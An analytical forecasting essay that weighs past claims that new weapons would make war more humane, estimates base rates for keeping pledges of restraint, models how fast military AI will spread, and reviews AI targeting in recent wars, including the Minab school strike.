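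Only one of the claims clearly proved true, and few people remember it. Around 1890, surgeons argued that the new rifle bullets, which were small and had a hard metal jacket, were more humane than soft lead ones. A decade later, army doctors in South Africa reported that many soldiers recovered quickly from wounds made by such bullets. Britain defended expanding bullets on the grounds that ordinary ones did not stop a charge, which also supports the surgeons' claim.

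### Two base rates

One of the nine claims of humane effect came true, so Laplace's rule gives (1 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 18%. Four of the eleven pledges of restraint held, which gives (4 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 38%. With so few cases, changing two of them matters a lot:

| Change | Claims of humane effect | Pledges of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 9: 18% | 4 of 11: 38% |
| Recode two doubtful cases as kept | 3 of 9: 36% | 6 of 11: 54% |
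| Drop two cases | 1 of 7: 22% | 2 of 9: 27% |

The recoded claims are about guided bombs in 1991 and drones, and the recoded pledges are the near certainty standard and the Dutch rule. The dropped claims are Gatling's, which concerned soldiers rather than civilians, and McNamara's, which was only partly humanitarian. The dropped pledges are those on nuclear and biological weapons, which were arguably easy to keep. A forecaster could also include India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but it is so similar to China's that it would add little information.

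The four pledges that were kept were promises to give up a weapon, or its first use, almost entirely. The seven that were not kept allowed a weapon to stay in service but limited its targets, how it was used or where. Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance that a pledge of the first kind will be kept and an 11% chance for the second. Treaties show much the same pattern, though anyone who compiles this list of pledges after seeing the treaty record may be inclined to find that pattern again.

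### Gatling's smaller armies

Gatling patented his gun in November 1862, during the American Civil War. In a letter that HistoryNet dates to 1877, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and the wounded, sick and dead return, most of the dead having died of disease. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling and His Gun* quotes his reasoning that if a gun let one man do the work of a hundred, countries would not need large armies, and far fewer men would face battle and disease.

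Gizmodo's *Is War Becoming More Humane?* says Gatling thought his gun was horrible enough to limit the damage of war. In his letter, Gatling argued instead that firepower would replace men. But a general whose soldiers can each do the work of a hundred doesn't have to shrink the army. Half the army would still have fifty times the old firepower, and a rival with the same guns would have good reason to keep more men. In the First World War, states had machine guns and still mobilised more than 60 million men. Disease did kill a smaller share of soldiers in later wars, but mostly because of better medicine and sanitation.

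Gatling wrote the letter fifteen years after patenting his gun, which he had been trying to sell ever since, so it may not be a reliable record of his motives.

### Precision bombing in the Second World War

In the 1930s American airmen theorized that bombers flying at high altitude in daylight would destroy particular factories and rail yards and, as a side benefit, kill fewer civilians. The theory depended on the Norden bombsight, which calculated when to release the bombs. In 1940 Theodore Barth, president of the company that made the bombsight, said that a 15-foot square was not a very difficult target from 30,000 feet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Daylight Precision Bombing* (2008), Air Corps bombardiers that year missed by an average of 400 feet from 15,000 feet.

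The Air Corps' planners were more realistic. In 1941 they assumed a 1.2% chance that a bomber at 20,000 feet would hit a target 100 feet square, and estimated that they would need about 220 bombers for a 90% chance of destroying it. When forecasters can find planning figures like these, they should prefer them to claims made to promote a weapon.

Bombing was less accurate in combat, and the average miss in 1943 was 1,200 feet. In an October raid that year on ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, only one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of its target and the Americans lost 60 bombers, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight* page. Clouds and smoke hid the targets, and German fighters forced the bombers into formations that spread their bombs too widely for a small target.

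The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found that about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, with a peak of 70% in February 1945. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an average of 31.8% for the Eighth Air Force, which flew from Britain, though the two figures may not cover the same raids. Even at 31.8%, about two-thirds of the bombs fell outside that 1,000-foot radius, which covers 29 hectares and could include many houses in a German city.

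Britain had already discovered how inaccurate its night raids were. In August 1941 the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compared bomber crews' reports with photographs from their aircraft. His study, the Butt Report, found that only one in three aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, the figure was one in ten. Postwar studies found that 49% of the bombs dropped in the year to May 1941 had fallen in open country.

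Bomber Command responded to the Butt Report by choosing targets large enough to hit, which meant cities, rather than by bombing less. From 1942 on, it sent 56% of its sorties against cities. The aiming point within a city could still be hard to hit. In one raid on Berlin, only five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of it, according to an official history from the Government of Canada.

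The Americans kept closer to their pledge in Europe, where they aimed less than 4% of their bombs at civilians. But that figure classifies bombs by their intended target, so a bomb aimed by radar through cloud at a rail yard presumably counts as an attack on a military target, even if it fell on the streets nearby.

Over Japan they largely gave up the pledge. High winds carried the bombers over their targets too fast for the Norden sight, and the weather allowed visual bombing on only about four days a month. General Haywood Hansell persisted with precision attacks until January 1945, when Curtis LeMay replaced him. On the night of 9 March, LeMay sent bombers to drop incendiaries on Tokyo from low altitude, killing about 84,000 people. He still ordered precision raids when the weather was good, and they made up 45.5% of his air force's sorties in the war.

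### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping it from sending troops and supplies south. Roger Fisher, a law professor, had suggested building a barrier to block them so that the United States could stop bombing the North. McNamara adopted the idea, though he also wanted to lose fewer American aircraft.

Igloo White, the part that survived, was a system for finding trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked. American forces planted about 20,000 sensors, mostly from the air, to detect sounds or ground vibrations. Aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where analysts used two IBM computers to work out where a convoy was heading and how fast. Attack aircraft could arrive within five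 minutes.

The Nation's *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New* argues that Igloo White's computers decided where and when to drop the bombs. This is slightly overstated, since analysts interpreted the signals and an airborne command post controlled the strikes. In today's terms, the system was closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon. But often no one saw the target. An Air Force general explained in 1971 that aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone because the sensors could not locate each truck precisely. The Nation adds that the system could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

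The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, according to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history. Intelligence agencies discounted the pilots' claims by 75%, which would leave 11,500. An Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, so the true figure remains in dispute. Nalty concluded that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy.

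The North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors with truck recordings, herds of animals and buckets of urine. They also ran convoys in the early evening, between the day and night patrols. The bombing of the North did stop in 1968, but the Air Force increased its attacks in Laos, and in 1972 the United States bombed the North again.

### Guided bombs from Baghdad to Mosul

American aircraft first used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, and by the 1990s such weapons could land within 10 feet of the aiming point. Films of guided weapons dominated television coverage of the 1991 Gulf War, although L'Homme and Perez point out that these were a tiny fraction of the weapons the coalition used. In February 1991, American crews aimed two guided bombs at a building in Baghdad's Amiriyah district, and both hit it. Planners thought the building was a military command post. It was also an air-raid shelter,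 and about 400 civilians died.

Even with accurate weapons, the military had to decide how many civilian deaths were acceptable. L'Homme and Perez write that for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US military set a threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths, so an attack on a single important target could go ahead even if planners expected it to kill 29 civilians.

The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged that 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017). The reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked this on the ground. In a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Those who don't count and those who can't count*, they report that one in five of the 103 strikes they identified in three areas under Islamic State control had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate.

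If those 103 strikes were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 12% and 28%. Even 12% is about 19 times the official figure. But the 103 strikes were in only three areas, and strikes on fighters in open country may have killed civilians less often.

Khan later obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. The New York Times published the results in December 2021, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints them. Khan found that the bombs nearly always hit what the crews aimed at, and that most mistakes were made before the strike. The Pentagon's files listed misidentification as a factor in 4% of cases, but at the places Khan visited it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Almost three quarters of the casualties involved a failure to notice that civilians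 were present. Some strikes involved both errors.

The Pentagon's investigators had little chance of finding such errors because they visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. In July 2016, American special forces reported killing 85 fighters near the Syrian village of Tokhar, and a military investigation found that 7 to 24 civilians might also have died. Khan documented the deaths of more than 120 villagers who had been sheltering in four houses at the edge of the village.

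### How promises fail

Suppose a commander wants to bomb a house on a busy street. An unguided bomb would kill about 20 bystanders, so the commander refuses to use it. A small guided bomb would kill two, so the commander approves the strike, and two civilians die who would have lived if only the unguided bomb had been available. Larry Lewis, who studied drone strikes in Afghanistan, describes this effect in the article reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. He thinks American forces have used new weapons, including a missile with blades, to make attacks they could not have made before rather than to reduce the risk to civilians.

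Target lists also grow. Bomber Command went from bombing oil plants to bombing whole cities, and drone crews went from targeting known terrorists to targeting men whose names they did not know. In Mosul in early 2017, the American military removed a hospital from its no-strike list after concluding that only Islamic State was using it. Analysts had seen images of children there and decided that attacking at night would avoid harming them, but the strike killed four civilians.

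When the intelligence is wrong, accuracy can make the result worse, because a guided bomb aimed at the wrong house is more likely to hit it than an unguided one.

Under pressure, armed forces loosen their rules or find ways to satisfy them on paper. As the fighting in Iraq intensified, commanders on the ground gained more authority to call in strikes, and analysts sometimes checked for civilians using as little as 11 seconds of video. The Dutch air force would carry out a strike only if planners expected no civilian deaths. In June 2015, American planners wanted it to hit a car-bomb factory near apartment buildings in Hawija, Iraq, and they reworked the plan until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The strike set off the explosives in the factory and killed as many as 70 people.

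Enemy fighters who know that aircraft can hit any isolated camp also have good reason to move into towns, where airstrikes endanger more civilians. A Pentagon spokesman partly attributed the deaths in Khan's investigation to Islamic State's habit of living among civilians and using them as shields.

Some claims were never realistic. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that programme managers competing for money have an incentive to oversell. Its examples include the US Navy's rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon that officials called revolutionary. The Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million. Gatling and Barth had a similar incentive, since they were also selling something.

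### Compared with what?

Defenders of precision weapons can fairly object that the table compares the weapons with what was promised for them. Civilians are better off if a new weapon does less harm than whatever the army would otherwise have used. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told Gizmodo that, in general, more precise weapons mean a lower risk to civilians. In the 1940s an air force needed about 9,000 bombs to destroy one building, while some modern bombs land within five feet of the target.

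The strategist Peter Singer added that people now condemn strikes that kill a handful of civilians, although in the 1940s they accepted the firebombing of Tokyo. The Pentagon counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about a sixth of the toll in Tokyo on one night. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the weapons themselves reduced civilian deaths, because LeMay was trying to burn the city down.

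By this standard, five of the nine claims probably hold up: those about jacketed bullets, daylight bombing (compared with attacks on whole cities), smart mines (compared with long-lasting ones), and guided bombs in both 1991 and the war against Islamic State. Laplace's rule gives (5 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 55%. The two claims about guided bombs concern much the same technology, and counting them as one lowers the estimate to 50%. Most of these judgements are inferences, because no one has directly compared the two methods on the same target.

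The higher rate applies only to harm per attack, and it assumes that the army would have attacked anyway. Gizmodo reports that civilians have made up about half of war casualties for a century, even though weapons have become far more accurate. Many other things affect that share, such as how much of the fighting takes place in cities, but its stability is a reason not to expect more accurate weapons to reduce total civilian harm.

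### Arkin's case for machines

The best-known claim that AI could make war more humane comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In a 2009 book, he argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until someone is clearly hostile. It won't shoot out of fear or revenge, and it could combine information from more sensors than a soldier under fire can. Arkin cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

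Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the rules and block any that broke them. He expected machines to do better than people in some narrow situations, though not to be perfect, and he supported a moratorium until they could. According to The Nation, American delegates to the CCW talks went further in 2021 and insisted that autonomous weapons would distinguish civilians from combatants better than people.

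Arkin compared the machine with the soldier it would replace, so 55% is a fairer starting point for his claim than 18%. But none of the nine weapons was built to recognise civilians, so neither figure shows whether software can do it, and good tests of the software should count for more than the base rate.

The past cases are more useful for checking whether Arkin's machines would address the causes of the harm. The machines would act without fear or anger, but much of the harm in Khan's investigation came from people who were watching screens far from danger and who misread what they saw or never saw the civilians. Software could help by examining hours of video instead of 11 seconds, but it could not have detected people under the roofs at Tokhar.

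The ethical governor would also work only while the army kept its rules strict. An army could raise the number of civilian deaths it accepts from zero to 29 by changing a setting. A promise not to do so would be a pledge to limit a weapon that stays in service, and the base rate for keeping such pledges is 11%.

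## Estimating how fast military AI will spread

A forecaster also needs to estimate how quickly military AI will spread, because an army can keep or break a promise about a weapon only once it has the weapon. Two theories lead to quite different estimates, because in one a new technology is something a force buys and learns to use, and in the other it is a change in the whole economy.

### Cost and organisational change

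Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in a 2010 book. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the theory predicts who will adopt an innovation and when, based on how much money it takes (mostly the cost per unit) and how much a force must change its organisation. A cheap weapon that suits existing units should spread quickly, while an expensive one should stay with rich states. If a weapon requires a new way of fighting, established forces should struggle and newcomers may overtake them.

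Aircraft carriers are expensive, and a navy needs years of practice to launch, land and protect aircraft at sea. Britain had a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet few navies have ever used carriers in combat. Most countries that worried about carriers bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, a response that a forecaster who counted only carriers would have missed.

Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group that adopts it has to change how it recruits and trains people. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) found that leading older groups, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while many young groups did. Al-Qaeda had money and weapons but few fixed habits. It sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two American embassies in 1998.

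Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli dispute this case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and in their reply to Horowitz's defence, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz measured a group's age from its founding to 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups in the data that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of these may have formed because they wanted to carry out suicide attacks, in which case their youth does not explain why they adopted the tactic.

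Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz treated every group that didn't adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so, when some may not have wanted to. When they added the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army as a measure of motive, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure of motive. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fix the problem with the measure of age.

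The same objection applies to carriers, since a country without one may have no use for it. Gilli and Gilli still accept that organisational problems slow the spread of some innovations, including drone warfare. Adoption-capacity theory therefore seems useful as a list of obstacles, but a forecaster also has to ask who wants the weapon.

### What electricity did to armed forces

In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe argue that AI will affect armed forces much as electricity did. They expect a general-purpose technology to improve many military activities a little and to raise the output of the factories that supply the army, but only over decades. Forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry should gain most.

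People in the late nineteenth century expected electric weapons. One magazine predicted in 1896 that electric rays would revolutionise war, and Richard Gatling, whose gun was supposed to shrink armies, said a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. Instead, armed forces got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns. The dreadnought, the most famous battleship of the period, relied on electrical communications and range-finding to shoot accurately from a long distance.

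Ding and Dafoe date several of these changes. The last column below adds each delay to 2012, around when breakthroughs in deep learning began the current wave of AI.

| Change | Enabling invention | Widespread use | Delay | Same delay from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1888 | 1914 | 26 years | 2038 |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | 1886 | 1914 | 28 years | 2040 |
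| Electric power in American factories | About 1880 | 1920s | About 40 years | 2050s |
| Radio in the German air force | 1888 | 1938 | 50 years | 2062 |
| Electrically powered miniguns in American forces | 1886 | 1960s | About 80 years | 2090s |

Ding and Dafoe estimate that the wait for AI could last until around the 2050s, which matches the delay in factories, but the leading navy of the day was more than ten years faster. The starting dates are also debatable. The British navy first fired guns electrically in the early 1870s, before the 1886 motor that supposedly made this possible. Counting from the dynamo of 1866 would lengthen the delay from 28 years to 48.

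Their evidence about industry comes mainly from comparing Britain with Russia. Russia's military sponsored research and trained scientists, and in 1904 it was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men.

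Russia was also poorer than Britain in general, so Ding and Dafoe checked submarines, which have few civilian uses, and found that Russia did not lag as badly there. It had 18 modern submarines before the war, and in the Baltic one class sank eight merchant ships, compared with 15 for the British boats. This is a sensible check, but the evidence still covers only one technology and two countries, and the Russian submarines suffered from depending on German engines.

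Horowitz argues that AI should spread quickly if civilian companies lead its development. Ding and Dafoe counter that buying a single dynamo shouldn't count as adopting electricity. The two theories partly answer different questions, and both could be right if many states soon own some military AI but only a few use it well.

### Fitting a curve to armed drones

Counts of adopters often follow an S-shaped logistic curve. A few states start, others copy or buy from them, and growth slows as the willing buyers run out. The formula is

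*s*(*t*) = *c* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))),

where *s* is the share of states with the technology in year *t*, *c* is the share that will ever have it, *r* is the speed of spread, and *m* is the year when half of the eventual adopters have it.

Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) can be used to test the curve. It covers large, reusable drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, and leaves out small drones and those that destroy themselves. Of its 54 operators, 5 had acquired armed drones by the end of 2014, 10 by the end of 2015, 13 by 2016, 14 by 2017, 15 by 2018 and 17 by 2019. A few of the acquisition dates are judgement calls. For example, the Dutch government approved arming its Reapers in 2023 but confirmed only in August 2026 that they were flying with weapons.

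Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2019 had fitted the curve to those six numbers and projected it to 2026. The result depends on the ceiling and even on the method of fitting:

| Ceiling | Method | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | Smallest squared errors in the counts | 16–17 states |
| All 193 UN members | Smallest squared errors in the counts | 50 states |
| All 193 UN members | Straight line through the log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) | 67 states |
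| What happened by November 2026 | | 54 states |

The curve that best fitted the early numbers gave the worst forecast. Only one state a year had joined in 2017 and 2018, so the spread looked almost finished. But the year-end count then rose from 21 in 2020 to 27, 34, 42, 48 and 53 over the next five years. More data didn't solve the problem. A forecaster who applied the log-odds method to every year up to 2023 would have predicted 65 for 2026.

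The supply of armed drones changed. Most of the states that acquired them between 2013 and 2018 bought them from China, and after that Turkey became the main seller. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that African countries received about two military drone transfers a year from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from 2020 to September 2023. The academic dataset in *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) ends in 2019, just before this second wave of sales.

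The new sellers also supplied some of the organisational capacity that buyers lacked. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in a war that autumn, possibly with Turkish contractors flying them. Italy already flew unarmed Reapers when the United States approved arming them in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition delayed the armed version until 2023. Italy had far more money and experience than Azerbaijan, so the comparison supports Gilli and Gilli's point that adoption depends partly on how much a country wants the weapon.

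Counting pending orders has worked better than fitting curves, at least over two or three years. In 2018, Drone Wars UK's *New research shows rise in number of states deploying armed drones* listed 12 states that had used armed drones and nine that were close to having them, for a total of 21. In later data, the number of operators reached 21 at the end of 2020, though the match is partly luck because the 2018 figures used a somewhat different definition. In March 2023 there were 34 operators and 14 likely buyers, and by March 2025 there were 48 operators, according to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). There are now eight more states on the list, which suggests about 62 operators by 2029, when several of the deliveries are due.

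Growth has slowed again, from 23 new operators in the three years to the end of 2023 to 11 in the three years since. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* suggests that Turkey's main manufacturer may be short of capacity, the market may be full, or buyers may be waiting to see whether cheaper one-way drones are better. After what happened in 2019, a forecaster shouldn't assume the market is full.

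Estimates also depend on definitions. In March 2020 the Center for the Study of the Drone (2020) could confirm armed drones in only 12 of the 95 countries with military drones. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted 18 countries in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, using data up to 2019. A forecast that at least 15 countries would have armed drones could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which count was used.

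### Three kinds of AI, three speeds

The share of states with armed drones rose from 3% to 22% in the nine years after 2014. The rough estimates below for the nine years to 2035 start from that increase and adjust it for cost and organisational change.

| Kind of AI | Cost | Organisational change | Share of states by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance software for cheap drones | Hundreds of dollars per drone | Small | 25–50% |
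| Command software that proposes targets | High, though a supplier can do much of the work | Moderate | 10–30% |
| A force reorganised around AI | Very high | Very large | Under 2% |

Guidance software should spread fastest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. It also cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. If a drone costs $500 and 15% arrive, each arrival costs about $3,300. If the module raises the drone's cost to $800 and 75% arrive, each arrival costs about $1,100. A force can add the module without changing much else, because a pilot still flies the drone.

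Rebels can buy such equipment too. According to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of non-state groups using them rose from 6 to 91. This looks like the pattern Horowitz describes for suicide bombing, and here too it is unclear whether the new groups were more flexible or just had more reason to adopt.

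Many of these modules only keep a drone flying toward a target that a pilot has already chosen, so they don't make it an autonomous weapon. A 50% forecast for guidance software would be much too high for weapons that choose their own targets. The second model question is whether a 2031 inventory will list at least 20 states that hold weapons with an autonomous attack mode. The number of states with armed drones rose from 10 to 21 in five years, then from 21 to 42 in three. If ten states hold weapons with an autonomous attack mode at the start of 2027, the chance of reaching 20 in about four years is close to 50%.

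Command software needs good data and staff who know how to use it. In 2024 the manager of a US Army AI project described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled. Rich forces can pay a company to organize and label their data, and poorer ones may buy a simpler product, much as they bought TB2s with training included. Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, countries with many AI engineers will still benefit more from the software.

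Hardly any force will reorganise itself around AI by 2035. Both theories predict this, because the change resembles both carrier warfare and electrification. The Pentagon has ordered its forces to become "AI-first", but the order only begins the reorganisation.

### Eight obstacles in the US military

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, studied drones to learn what slows the spread of AI within the American armed forces. Steckler identified eight bottlenecks and considered which would disappear in an all-out war against an equally powerful enemy.

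| Bottleneck | Evidence from drones and related systems | In an all-out war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models on small devices perform about 30% worse than lab versions | More money would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired attack helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, even after some units had stopped taking the drones on deployments | Would give way after early setbacks |
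| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says limits on Chinese parts make American drones 100 times as expensive to build | Output would rise, but key parts would stay scarce |
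| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019 | Would speed up, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | A warship captain fighting the Houthis in 2024 delayed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Would remain difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire, depending on the war | Some delay would remain |

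Replicator failed for several of these reasons. It had no budget of its own, so it relied on the armed services' money and contracts. A committee of the services chose mostly Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. The programme also gave units no new guidance on how to fight with the drones.

The Shadow case shows that a force can appear to adopt a technology without using it. Steckler's own squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army published papers praising the idea as late as 2024, months after announcing it would end the programme. A forecaster who relied on such awards and papers would have counted the programme as a success.

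In exceptional cases, militaries adopt new weapons quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian one, and the drone was flying in combat within a year. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Its soldiers can stop using a cheap drone that fails.

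Steckler's evidence comes from personal experience and interviews, many with people who want faster reform, and it covers one unusually large military. Some of the obstacles, such as testing, are worth keeping. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%, which may get weapons to soldiers sooner but makes them more likely to fail.

War removes some obstacles to adoption, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of war separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war by 2035, and that the United States has a 30% chance of reorganising its forces around AI by then if the war happens and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 3%, or about 6%, and more than half of it comes from the case in which war happens.

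### Does AI improve too fast for the old delays to apply?

The delay may be shorter for AI. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that each new general-purpose technology has taken less time to raise productivity. Electricity needed generators and wiring, whereas AI software can run on computers that armed forces already own. AI could also do some of the slow work of adoption, such as labelling old data or writing code to connect systems. Electricity could not do the equivalent work of redesigning factories, so its history may be a poor guide to this part of the delay.

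Ding and Dafoe argue that people confuse fast progress in a technology with fast adoption. Electrical technology also kept improving, but armed forces still took decades to adopt it. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board, an objection that better radios wouldn't have removed. The US Army recently took twelve years to replace its fitness test, even though the change involved no new technology.

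Fast improvement may even cause delays. If a supplier replaces a model every few months, testers have to start again each time and officers have a reason to wait for the next version. Physical limits also remain. Ukraine has spent years trying to stop relying on Chinese drone parts and hasn't fully managed it, despite the intense pressure of war.

AI seems likely to spread faster as software in offices and headquarters than in uses that require new equipment, careers or units. Halving the forty-year delay would bring the date forward from the 2050s to about 2032, but peacetime forces would have to change faster than the British navy did with radio. A central estimate of around 2040 for the leading forces, with a wide range on both sides, is easier to defend. If a large force disbanded existing units or changed whom it promotes because of AI, that would be an early sign that the 2040 estimate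 is too late.

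## What military AI has shown so far

The estimates in the previous sections are based on older weapons, but armed forces have now used AI in several wars, and forecasts should also take that short record into account. Much of the public information about this use comes from anonymous officials, companies selling the systems, and enemies of the forces using them. Their accounts should get less weight than an armed force's own admissions or the findings of outside investigators.

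### Maven, from drone video to the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not watch all the video its drones collected. Google helped write software that found objects in the video. It left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took a leading role. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) cites reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that the military was already using Maven in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

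In October 2019, American special forces raided the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria. According to Manson, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were driving home after work. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Manson is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it. American drone crews had made the same kind of mistake in signature strikes.

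Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The finding is a better argument against the claim that Maven makes strikes more humane, because after more than eight years of use there is no public evidence that it spares civilians.

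Maven was roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor basis for forecasting Maven's accuracy in 2030. But the military kept using Maven even though it was less accurate than human analysts, which suggests that it valued the software for its speed.

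In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding and spread its use across the armed forces. Maven reached this point nine years after it began, whereas the British navy took 26 years to go from the invention of radio to its widespread use. The comparison is a little unfair to the navy, because the count for Maven starts with a military project rather than an invention. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 gives 14 years, which is still moderately strong evidence that software for headquarters spreads faster than electricity did. It provides little evidence of how soon a force will reorganise around AI.

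The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. It also cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Anthropic's model Claude suggested coordinates and ranked targets. Neither report shows that AI chose a target without a person's approval. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that Israel's military was also using Maven.

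A pace of 1,000 targets a day isn't proof that AI made it possible, because coalition aircraft carried out about 1,000 strikes a day without AI for six weeks in the 1991 Gulf War. The change seems to be in how much staff time each target takes.

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This closely resembles Igloo White, which also found targets quickly but did not close North Vietnam's supply route.

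### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Airwars (2026) also counts at least 157 dead. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

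There is little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. They were Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has. In March an American official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike, that it had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the attack was a war crime (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

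The American government has come close to admitting responsibility but has not done so. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon still had not released them in late September.

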